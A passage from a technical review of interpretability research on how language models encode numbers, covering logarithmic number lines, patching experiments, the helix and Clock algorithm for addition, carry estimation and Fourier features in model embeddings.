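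Accuracy was at chance, between 47 and 50%, in all comparisons of durations and lengths. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a model can have logarithmic geometry without being able to use it. But the questions often required unit conversion, such as comparing 200 days with one year. The registered plan was to switch to a single unit if the models represented equal quantities differently in different units. The models did represent them differently, but Cacioli didn't run the single-unit version. The models may have failed because they couldn't convert units, and may still be able to compare durations that are all in seconds.

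### Patching the magnitude direction

Cacioli fitted a probe to log n, shifted hidden states along the probe's direction during the comparison task, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Shifts along ten random directions served as the control.

| Model and layer | Mean change in probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
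| Llama, layer 23 | 0.011 or 0.001 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

The logarithmic pattern was clearest at layer 23 in Llama and layer 22 in Mistral. For pushing the state at Llama's layer 23, the paper's table gives a change of 0.001, but its text gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. The 0.011 figure is more likely to be right, because only the figures in the text clearly produce the reported ratio of 1.22. If so, the push did affect the answer, but pushing in a random direction worked almost as well. In Mistral, the effect nearly disappeared at layer 22, but its advantage over random directions shrank only a little.

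Cacioli concludes that the models use magnitude in early layers and that the clearer geometry in later layers plays no part in the comparison. The early effect is small but is good evidence that something along this direction matters. The exact direction is uncertain because the probe fitted 26 numbers with 4,096 weights, and many other directions would have fitted them equally well. The first principal component correlated with log n at above 0.80, but in the categorical perception study it also correlated with whether a number had one digit or two, so the direction may partly encode the number of digits.

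The lack of a specific effect in late layers is weaker evidence, since it may depend on the strength of the push. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined this problem by steering 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the raw size of the push was fixed. This trend disappeared when they scaled each push to the length of the hidden state, chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, or used a different measure of success. Concept directions worked best about 80% of the way through the Qwen3 models, so late layers can respond to steering in general.

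In the categorical perception study, Cacioli pushed Llama's hidden states along a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. He made the push proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector, which could affect comparisons between layers. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer. If they spread out tenfold, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so the push shrinks tenfold when it should grow tenfold. The effect on Llama's confidence fell from 0.621 at layer 5 to 0.018 at layer 16, and some of this drop may come from the weaker push.

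### Why small numbers might get more room

Cacioli explains the logarithmic spacing with efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited capacity should encode common stimuli more finely than rare ones. If small numbers are much more common than large ones, they should be spaced farther apart.

Wu and colleagues derive how much room a code should give each number. Let p(n) be how often the number n occurs and s(n) the share of the code's room it gets, so the s(n) add up to 1. Noise is the same throughout the code, so a number with more room is easier to distinguish from its neighbours. The goal is to maximize the sum of p(n)·log s(n), which weights each number by its frequency. Moving a tiny amount of room ε from m to n changes this sum by ε(p(n)/s(n) − p(m)/s(m)). At the optimum no such move helps, so p(n)/s(n) is the same for all numbers, and each number gets room in proportion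 to its frequency. If frequency falls as 1/n, then 2 gets ten times as much room as 20, and positions on the resulting line follow log n.

Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of integers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, which Cacioli considers close enough to 1/n to produce approximately logarithmic compression. But in the derivation by Wu and colleagues, an exponent of 0.77 gives positions that grow roughly as n^0.23. Each tenfold increase in n would then cover about 1.7 times the distance of the one before, whereas the exponent of 0.01 fitted to the hidden states makes these distances nearly equal. The models therefore compress numbers more than the derivation predicts. Cacioli suggests that this is partly because numbers share the hidden state with much other information.

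The evidence is also correlational. Cacioli didn't train models on text with different number frequencies, and OpenWebText may differ from these models' training data. The link Awad and colleagues found between number frequencies and compression fits efficient coding, but it is also a correlation.

Cacioli also tested efficient coding by measuring local precision, defined as one divided by the distance between the representations of neighbouring numbers in the sample. Precision was expected to fall as numbers grew, but for numbers it did so only in Llama. This result is weak evidence for or against efficient coding, because a code that gives small numbers more room puts them further apart, which lowers their precision by this definition. The ratio between neighbouring numbers in the sample also varies widely, from about 1.1 (9 to 10) to 2 (1 to 2).

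The theory assumes noise, but the same prompt always produces the same hidden state. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore used the variation among the five sentences as a substitute. Cacioli tested whether this variation grew in proportion to n, as in the linear model of the human number line, and found that it shrank slightly, which the paper describes as the opposite of human noise. However, if a code is already logarithmic, constant variation produces Weber's law, and the variation in whole hidden states was nearly constant. It shrank more along the first principal component, where 1,000 varied only about a quarter as much as 1 in both instruction-tuned models. Variation also correlated strongly with how common a number was, perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts.

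### What the distances could miss

Except for 15, every number above 10 in the first study was a multiple of 10. All multiples of 10 share one position on circles of period 2, 5 or 10, so these circles don't affect the distances between them. If each hidden state contained both a logarithmic line and a large circle for the last digit, the distances among 20, 30, 100 and 500 would still look purely logarithmic. Only pairs that include 15 or a number below 10 could reveal the circle.

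Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the three predictions explained less than 20% of the variance in most layers for some model and type of quantity. They always explained more, so Cacioli never looked for them. But a good logarithmic fit doesn't rule out periodic patterns, especially with this choice of numbers, so the study isn't evidence against the periodic codes that other researchers have found.

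In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found a direction that separates odd from even digits, a distinction with period 2. It was almost perpendicular to the direction for magnitude, at 88.8 degrees. However, their sentences named the property, as in "The set of odd numbers includes three", so some of the separation may come from the word "odd".

Cacioli acknowledges that RSA also does not show that a model stores log n as a single value. Suppose each neuron responds most strongly to one number, and all the response curves have the same width on a logarithmic axis, as in the monkey recordings. The distance between the responses to two numbers would then depend on their ratio, even though no neuron's activity would rise steadily with n.

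Wu and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters on the numbers 1 to 40 and found neurons with both monotonic and bell-shaped responses. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, all of the selected neurons' activations rose or fell steadily. When they used a criterion that allowed for a peak in the middle, they found bell-shaped responses in every model, although these were rare or absent among the best-tuned neurons in Qwen models. The apparent code therefore depended on the selection rule, much as it depends on the choice of projection.

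Two codes can also work equally well but have different distances between their responses. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle leaves the code just as useful, because a later stage can adjust its weights. But the rotation can change the similarity between the responses to two stimuli a quarter-turn apart from 0 to 0.5. This matters most for circular codes. The example doesn't undermine the logarithmic result, because number size has no comparable symmetry in text, where multiplying every number by ten would make the numbers much rarer. The paper also cites studies in which very different systems had similar tables of distances, which is more relevant to Cacioli's claim that Llama, Mistral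 and Qwen converged on the same geometry.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that RSA can mislead because, like PCA, it gives the most weight to whatever varies most.

### Similarity in place of reaction time

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the distance, size and ratio effects known from human reaction times. They tested six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, on the numbers 1 to 9. A model doesn't take longer over harder comparisons within a single pass, so they used the cosine similarity between hidden states as a stand-in for reaction time, assuming that numbers with more similar hidden states would take longer to tell apart.

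On average across models, layers and formats, a straight line explained 95% of the variance for the distance effect and 65% for the size effect, and an exponential curve explained 79% for the ratio effect. The size effect was strong for digits but much weaker for number words.

Shah and colleagues' test for the size effect does not establish that the models' number line is compressed. The test averages the similarities of all pairs with the same smaller number. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 differ by as much as 8, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8, 8 and 9, differs by 1. For a smaller number m, the average difference is (10 − m)/2, which falls steadily as m rises. If similarity fell linearly with distance, an evenly spaced number line would therefore pass this test perfectly.

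They also arranged the numbers on a line to match the similarities between them as closely as possible. The positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the logarithms of 1 to 9. Evenly spaced positions would have reached about 0.95, so the recovered lines must have been quite irregular. In GPT-2's line, 2 lay too far from 1, and 9 lay far beyond 8. These irregularities are compatible with the strong distance effect because averaging over all pairs with the same difference hides them.

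Hu and colleagues used the same stand-in for the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math. They found nearly perfect distance and ratio effects in BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, but the size effect in Qwen2.5-Math was uneven. These results extend the earlier ones to a newer model and to sentences about different tasks, but they don't show that comparing 8 and 9 is harder for the model than comparing 1 and 2.

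Similarity between hidden states would predict the difficulty of a comparison only if the part of the model that compares numbers relied on the whole hidden state, including features unrelated to size, such as parity. That part would also need limited precision, because without noise a later layer can separate two very similar states perfectly by using the direction in which they differ.

The models' answers show little sign of difficulty with digits. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 showed a distance effect when comparing the sizes of animals, but was too certain in direct number comparisons for one to appear. In the categorical perception study, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen got at least 99.9% of number comparisons right, so Cacioli examined how strongly each model preferred its answer. At the same ratio, the preference was stronger when one number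 had more digits than the other, so the ratio alone doesn't determine how easy a comparison is for these models.

Models can also show a reversed distance effect, in which items further apart are harder to compare. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested many current models on ordered series. When the order came from training, accuracy was higher for items six places apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of model and dimension. When the models had to learn the series from the prompt, accuracy was lower for the more distant items in 15 of 22 models, and distant items took more reasoning in 15 of the 17 cases where the researchers could estimate it. This may be because a model has to link neighbouring pairs one by one when it learns a series from the prompt.

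## The helix that three models use for addition

A model can compare two numbers using only their order or ratio, but it needs their exact values to add them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) add two integers from 0 to 99. Most of the information the models use about each number fits a code made of one line and four circles, in which adding a number means turning the circles.

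### One line and four circles

In all three models, each number up to at least 361 is a single token, so each number in these problems has one hidden state and each answer is one token. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 problems, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked for patterns in GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, showed strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 wave disappeared when they used 361 numbers instead of 360, so they relied on later tests to confirm it. The first principal component was nearly straight from 0 to 99 but jumped at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space and limited their study to two-digit numbers, so the evidence for the helix covers only addends up to 99.

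They modelled the hidden state for a number a as h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) is this list of nine values:

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

The matrix C has one column for each value, and each column is a direction in the hidden state. The first value gives a position on a line, and each of the four pairs gives a position on a circle. An ordinary helix combines a line with one circle, so this code, which has four, is a generalized helix. For whole numbers, sin(2πa/2) is always zero, so the circle of period 2 is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The period of 100 was partly an assumption. Kantamneni and Tegmark distrusted the slow waves in the Fourier transform, and chose 100 because that wave was large and because people write numbers in base 10.

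The helix was fitted at a given layer by reducing the hidden states to 100 principal components, using linear regression to predict those components from B(a), and converting the result back to the full hidden state. The regression fits nine coefficients per component to 100 numbers, so it has much less freedom than a probe with thousands of weights. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. When the helix was fitted to the numbers in random order, it had no effect on the model's answers.

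Periodic number codes also appear in other models. Štefánik and colleagues found that different language models have very similar input embeddings for numbers. Tokenization may be one cause. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that tokenization determines whether periodic features appear in models trained on addition from scratch.

### Patching the fitted helix

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it into the model. For the problem 37 + 25, they would run the model on a different problem, such as 12 + 25, and replace the state at 12 with the helix's approximation of the state at 37. They then measured how much this raised the logit of 62, the score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities. They averaged over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. The table shows the results for GPT-J at each fit's best layer.

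| Task | Full state | Helix | Circles only | First nine principal components | Polynomial of degree nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
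| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full state. The first nine principal components had 73%, even though no other nine directions capture more variance. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles also worked better than the other approximations at most sizes.

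The helix did less well on other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it had 66% of the full effect, compared with 85% for the principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition, and that their hidden states may contain further structure for other tasks.

### Does the model use the line?

Leaving out the line lowers the score for addition by about 5%, from 7.21 to 6.83. The circles therefore contain most of the information GPT-J uses about the first number. This is plausible because each number from 0 to 99 has its own position on the circle of period 100, so the circles can identify it without the line.

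But the small gap doesn't show that GPT-J doesn't use the line. A sine wave of period 100 explains about 61% of the variance in the numbers 0 to 99, so a regression without the line can use that wave to reproduce part of the line. The directions for the line and this wave also aren't perpendicular in GPT-J, unlike most other pairs of directions. A clearer test would shift the hidden state along the line while keeping the circles fixed, but Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report one.

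The degree-nine polynomial includes the line and can closely follow a single wave of period 100, but it can't follow the ten waves of period 10 between 0 and 99. It scored 3.09 for addition, less than half the helix's score, so addition seems to depend heavily on the circles with short periods. Short periods seem to matter much less for multiplication by 1.5, where the polynomial and the circles scored almost the same, and for division by 5, where the polynomial matched the full helix.

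### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the circles, a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues first described in a much smaller network. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) summarizes the earlier study. The smaller network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. It saw 30% of the possible pairs in training but eventually solved all the others. It represented each number as angles on several circles, added the angles, and compared the result with each possible answer. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this the Clock algorithm.

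The table shows how the method works for 37 + 25, using the periods of the helix.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum of angles | Remainder of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, same as 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, same as 72° | 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 62 |

The circle of period 100 is enough in principle to find 62, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would give 61 or 63. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

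In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, move both helices to the last token. This happens mostly in layers 9 to 14.
3. MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, combine the two helices into a helix for a + b in layers 14 to 18.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits for the answer.

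Several experiments support this account. At some layers, patching in a nine-parameter helix for a + b at the last token worked better than patching in 27 principal components. Only 20 of the 448 attention heads were needed for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly move the helices for a and b, five output the helix for a + b, and four do both. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, and these neurons' inputs rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

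The third step remains partly unexplained. The cosine of a sum of two angles can be calculated by multiplying their cosines and sines: cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something similar, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. Small networks can also add numbers on circles using a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza algorithm. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the helix for a + b captured less of what the last token contributes to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified algorithm because its MLPs have a different design.

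The numbers 22 and 122 fall at the same point on each of the four circles. Sums go up to 198, so the model needs the line or a circle with a longer period to tell them apart. Many of the neurons that write GPT-J's answer have an effect on the logits with a strong component of period 200, which would separate the two numbers.

### Why not add on the line?

If GPT-J has a line on which numbers are almost evenly spaced, it could add two numbers by adding their positions on that line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with a line fitted to the first 50 principal components for the numbers 0 to 99. The line's R² was 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80% of them.

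The line is too noisy for exact sums, even with an R² of 0.997. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so this R² leaves a typical error of about 1.6. The test combines three such errors, one for each number being added and one for the position of the answer. If they are independent and normally distributed, the result lands within half a unit of the right answer only about 14% of the time. A line this precise would still be good enough for estimating a sum or comparing numbers that aren't very close. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't rule out a more precise line elsewhere in the model.

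### Distances between numbers

On the circles, numbers that are close in value can be far apart. Suppose all four circles have a radius of 1 and there is no line. The table shows how far 37 is from four other numbers on each circle. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

| From 37 to | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 2.40 |
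| 42 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 2.85 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The nearest of these numbers is 47, and even 87 is nearer than 38. Straight-line distance between hidden states therefore does not match numerical distance, and ranking the gaps between numbers by it would give the wrong order.

The real circles differ in size. In GPT-J, they generally get larger as the period grows, which shrinks the distance from 37 to 38 relative to the distance from 37 to 47. Without the line, 47 would be further from 37 than 38 is only if the circle of period 100 were at least about four times as large as the others. The line also pushes distant numbers apart. In GPT-J, the average distance between two numbers grows more and more slowly as their difference increases from 0 to 99, with a clear pattern that repeats every 10.

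GPT-J's mistakes fit this geometry. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Its answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against Kantamneni and Tegmark's initial suspicion that the model was failing to carry. They found that the logits for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the correct answer is 62, the model also gives high logits to 52 and 72. The logits tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which may explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

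### Shifting and doubling

Adding k to a number moves it 360k/T degrees around a circle of period T, whatever the number is. Adding 10, for example, moves it 36 degrees around the circle of period 100 and returns it to the same point on the other three. The step from 10 to 20 is therefore the same rotation as the step from 60 to 70. The circles preserve equal differences up to a multiple of the period, and the line puts the numbers in order. If the numbers are evenly spaced along the line, the helix as a whole is an interval scale from 0 to 99.

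On the helix, equal differences between numbers correspond to equal rotations rather than equal vectors. On the circle of period 100, the step from 60 to 70 points in the opposite direction to the step from 10 to 20, so adding h(20) − h(10) to h(60) would move the state in the right direction along the line but in the wrong direction on the circle. Simple steering experiments, which add the same vector to every hidden state, could therefore fail even when the code preserves equal differences perfectly.

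Equal ratios don't correspond to equal turns, because doubling a number doubles each of its angles, so the size of the turn depends on the starting number. On the circle of period 100, going from 10 to 20 is a turn of 36 degrees, while going from 40 to 80 is a turn of 144 degrees.

A single linear map can rotate every circle by a fixed angle, but it can't double every angle. The position of 2n on a circle of period T is the same as the position of n on a circle of period T/2, so a linear map can produce it only if the encoding of n also contains that second circle.

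| Circle for 2n | Circle needed for n | Is it in the fitted helix? |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | none, since 2n is always even | not needed |
| Period 5 | period 2.5 | no |
| Period 10 | period 5 | yes |
| Period 100 | period 50 | no |

*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. When a code is a linear function of its input, a linear map can carry out a transformation on the code only if the transformation needs no information that the code has discarded. Shifting meets the condition because each circle turns within its own plane. Doubling doesn't, because it needs a number's coordinates on the circle of period 50, which the code has discarded. Sun tested the theory on colour in vision networks, not on numbers.

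A linear readout of the circles can recover only part of a doubled number, but a model could still double the number with a nonlinear step. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, squaring the coordinates of a circle gives the doubled angle, and the Clock algorithm does much the same when it adds a number to itself. Doubling is also easy on the line, provided that the model represents the position of zero.

The helix may do badly at multiplication by 1.5 partly because it was fitted without a circle of period 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only even numbers for that task, so the result is even exactly when the original number is divisible by 4. The missing circle can't be the whole explanation, because the helix also had only 68% of the full effect when GPT-J solved x − a = 0, which just requires copying a.

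### Neurons that follow simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a single algorithm.

They found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer of Llama3-8B were enough for accurate answers. Many responded to recognizable patterns. For subtraction, one neuron was active when the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to remainders, such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron contributes a little to the right answer, and for 226 − 68 the contributions add up to favour 158. A program that compared neurons' activity with a list of such patterns classified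 91% of the important neurons.

To test whether these rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most rules, accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem had a much larger effect than switching off the same number of other important neurons. They also found this in Llama3-70B, and few other results in this field cover a model well above 8 billion parameters.

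The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that is active when a sum is odd follows a simple rule, but it could equally be part of a circle of period 2. A neuron that responds to a range of answers could depend on either the line or the circle of period 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The accounts mainly differ on whether the neurons calculate an angle together or each separately increase the probability of answers that fit their own rule.

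### Clusters of neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, that account for most of its contribution to addition. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that MLP instead, accuracy was still 86%.

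The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity repeats with its group's period as the sum increases, and its output pushes the hidden state in a direction within the plane of the corresponding circle. For 18 + 4, the pushes from the neurons in a group add up to an arrow pointing to roughly the right position for 22 on that circle. An individual neuron may seem to follow a simple rule, but together the neurons calculate an angle. This is good evidence for something like the Clock algorithm in Llama, the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark's own evidence was weakest.

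Llama also has a circle of period 50 for sums, which would supply the missing coordinates for doubling on the circle of period 100. But Feucht and colleagues found this circle at the last token, where the model computes the answer. Their experiments don't show that single numbers have such a circle at their own tokens, or that the model uses it for doubling.

Feucht and colleagues mainly asked how Llama answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Its hidden states for the months form a circle of period 12, which is a modular scale, so the model could answer by moving six steps around it. It seems instead to add 6 and 8 with the same neurons as in ordinary addition and then convert 14 to February. When they patched part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. These two numbers share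 a position on every circle they identified, because all six periods divide 100. Llama was also always right when the sum was at most 12, but right only 55% of the time when it had to wrap around to the start of the year. If it were moving around a circle of months, wrapping around should make no difference to its accuracy.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the positions on the circles directly. When they set the positions to the values for another sum, the answer usually moved towards that sum, for ordinary addition and for months, weekdays and hours. The angles therefore affect the answer, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the effect varied a lot between questions.

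### Ribbons and tori

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested which shape best fits the hidden states of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They examined addition and multiplication at the equals sign, just before the model answers. For each of many quantities, such as the sum or its last digit, they compared six shapes against a smooth curve with no periodic part. In all 338 comparisons with strong evidence for a particular shape, the best fit was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles with different periods).

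Kumar and colleagues' result doesn't count against the generalized helix, because the helix in their comparison had only one circle and none of the six shapes had four circles. They describe their result as a refinement of the earlier account.

A ribbon would change the scale in one respect, by making the steps between consecutive numbers unequal in length. The same turn covers more distance where the radius is larger. A ribbon's coordinates are n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) and the products of n with the cosine and the sine. If all five are present, one linear map still adds k to every number, so equal differences are preserved. Methods based on distances between hidden states would then find unequal spacing, even though a later layer could shift every number by the same amount.

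Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity they were probing or comes from a related one. They removed the directions for related quantities from the hidden states and fitted the shapes again. If the evidence for a shape didn't increase, they classified the shape as inherited. This happened in 81% of 1,330 cases, including every case for the digits of the answer and for the carries. A circle for the last digit of a sum may therefore just be part of the code for other quantities. But the rule is strict, because a shape counts as inherited even if the evidence for it is only slightly weaker after the removal.

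To test whether the models use the shapes, the researchers removed variation along either all the directions their probe had found or only those the shape occupies. The table shows the average fall in addition accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | All probe directions | Directions of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 2.0 |

Across both tasks and all three models, the shape's directions accounted for 61% of the effect. The share for addition was highest in GPT-J and lowest in Llama, which matches Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that their account fits Llama less well. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as other shapes did, so a model can rely on a shape that belongs to a different quantity from the one a researcher meant to study.

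### Carrying in longer sums

A helix can represent a whole number only if that number fits in one token. Some models split numbers into single digits and write their answers one digit at a time, so they must work out the carry from the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B using 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers.

They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. Each column to the right contributes the sum of its digits, divided by 10 for the nearest column, by 100 for the next and so on, and the potential is the total. If the next three columns add up to 9, 9 and 14, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.014 = 1.004, so the carry is 1. A small error could push the estimate below 1 and make the model carry 0.

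Errors of one in a digit were most common when the potential was close to a whole number and least common about halfway between two whole numbers. A model with normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, explained 80% of the variance in the error rate. That much noise would make the carry wrong nearly half the time at a potential of 1.004 and almost never at 1.5.

Wen and colleagues could also use simple probes on the last layer to read the sum of the digits in the current column and the carry. Answer digits calculated from the probes' outputs were correct 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the main source of error. In a third experiment, they pushed the hidden state from the average for "4, with a carry of 1" towards the average for "5, with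 a carry of 2", and the answer changed from 4 to 5. States near the boundary needed a smaller push. This fits their account, but the two averages differ in both the answer digit and the carry, so a push between them in the last layer would probably change the answer anyway.

The carry potential has order and meaningful distances, unlike a position on a circle. Wen and colleagues also found that 0 and 9 lie far apart in the last layer, whereas they would be neighbours on a circle of period 10. Qwen typically gets a single digit wrong by one, while GPT-J's whole answer is typically off by 10. But the two models were tested on different problems, and Wen and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, where the hidden state mostly reflects the digit the model is about to write.

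Carries can also be read from a model that doesn't split numbers into single digits. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that decoded the carries and the sum almost perfectly by about layer 19, but the separate digits of the answer only after about layer 28. Each probe for the sum only had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, so this order doesn't establish that the model finds the whole value before its digits. Yan didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the probes don't show whether Llama uses carries to add.

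## Periodic spectra: when a Fourier spike does and does not carry remainders

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods of their helix partly from a Fourier transform, then patched the circles into the models to check that they affect the output. The transform alone would have been much weaker evidence, because number embeddings can contain a strong wave of period 10 even when no linear probe can read a number's last digit from them.

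### Taking the spectrum

Suppose a model has one token for each number from 0 to 999. The input embeddings of these tokens form a table with a row for each number and a column for each coordinate. Each column is a sequence of 1,000 values, and the Fourier transform measures how strongly that sequence contains waves of different periods. For a period T, it multiplies the value for each n by cos(2πn/T) and adds up the products. It does the same with sin(2πn/T), then adds the squares of the two totals. Summing the results over all columns and dividing by 1,000 gives the power at period T. A spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

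Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520. Other pre-trained models had similar spectra.

A spike at period 10 can arise without a circle. A column that contains 1 for every multiple of 10 and 0 for every other number has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A probe could use this column to recognize numbers that end in 0, but not to tell 3 from 4. Round numbers are especially common in text, so a column that only reflected how common each number is would have some of the same spikes.

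### Removing waves from GPT-2 XL

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether waves affect a model's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out problems. They then removed the parts of the attention and MLP outputs that add waves of certain periods to the logits of the possible answers. The table shows the model's accuracy after these removals.

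| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods longer than 10.4 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of 10.4 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLP outputs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When they removed the short waves from the attention outputs, its errors were all smaller than 6. The long waves therefore seem to determine the approximate size of the answer, and the short waves the exact number. When they kept only the wave of period 2, the answer was correctly odd or even 99.6% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, the answers scattered around the right one and were exact less than 4% of the time.

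GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with frozen pre-trained embeddings. The experiment transferred the whole embeddings, so it doesn't show that their periodic components caused the improvement.

Larger closed models also make errors that fit this account. All the addition errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. But any method that sometimes gets the tens digit wrong would produce such errors, whether or not it uses waves.

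### A spike is necessary but not sufficient

In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. The same spikes appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in a collection of text, with no model involved.

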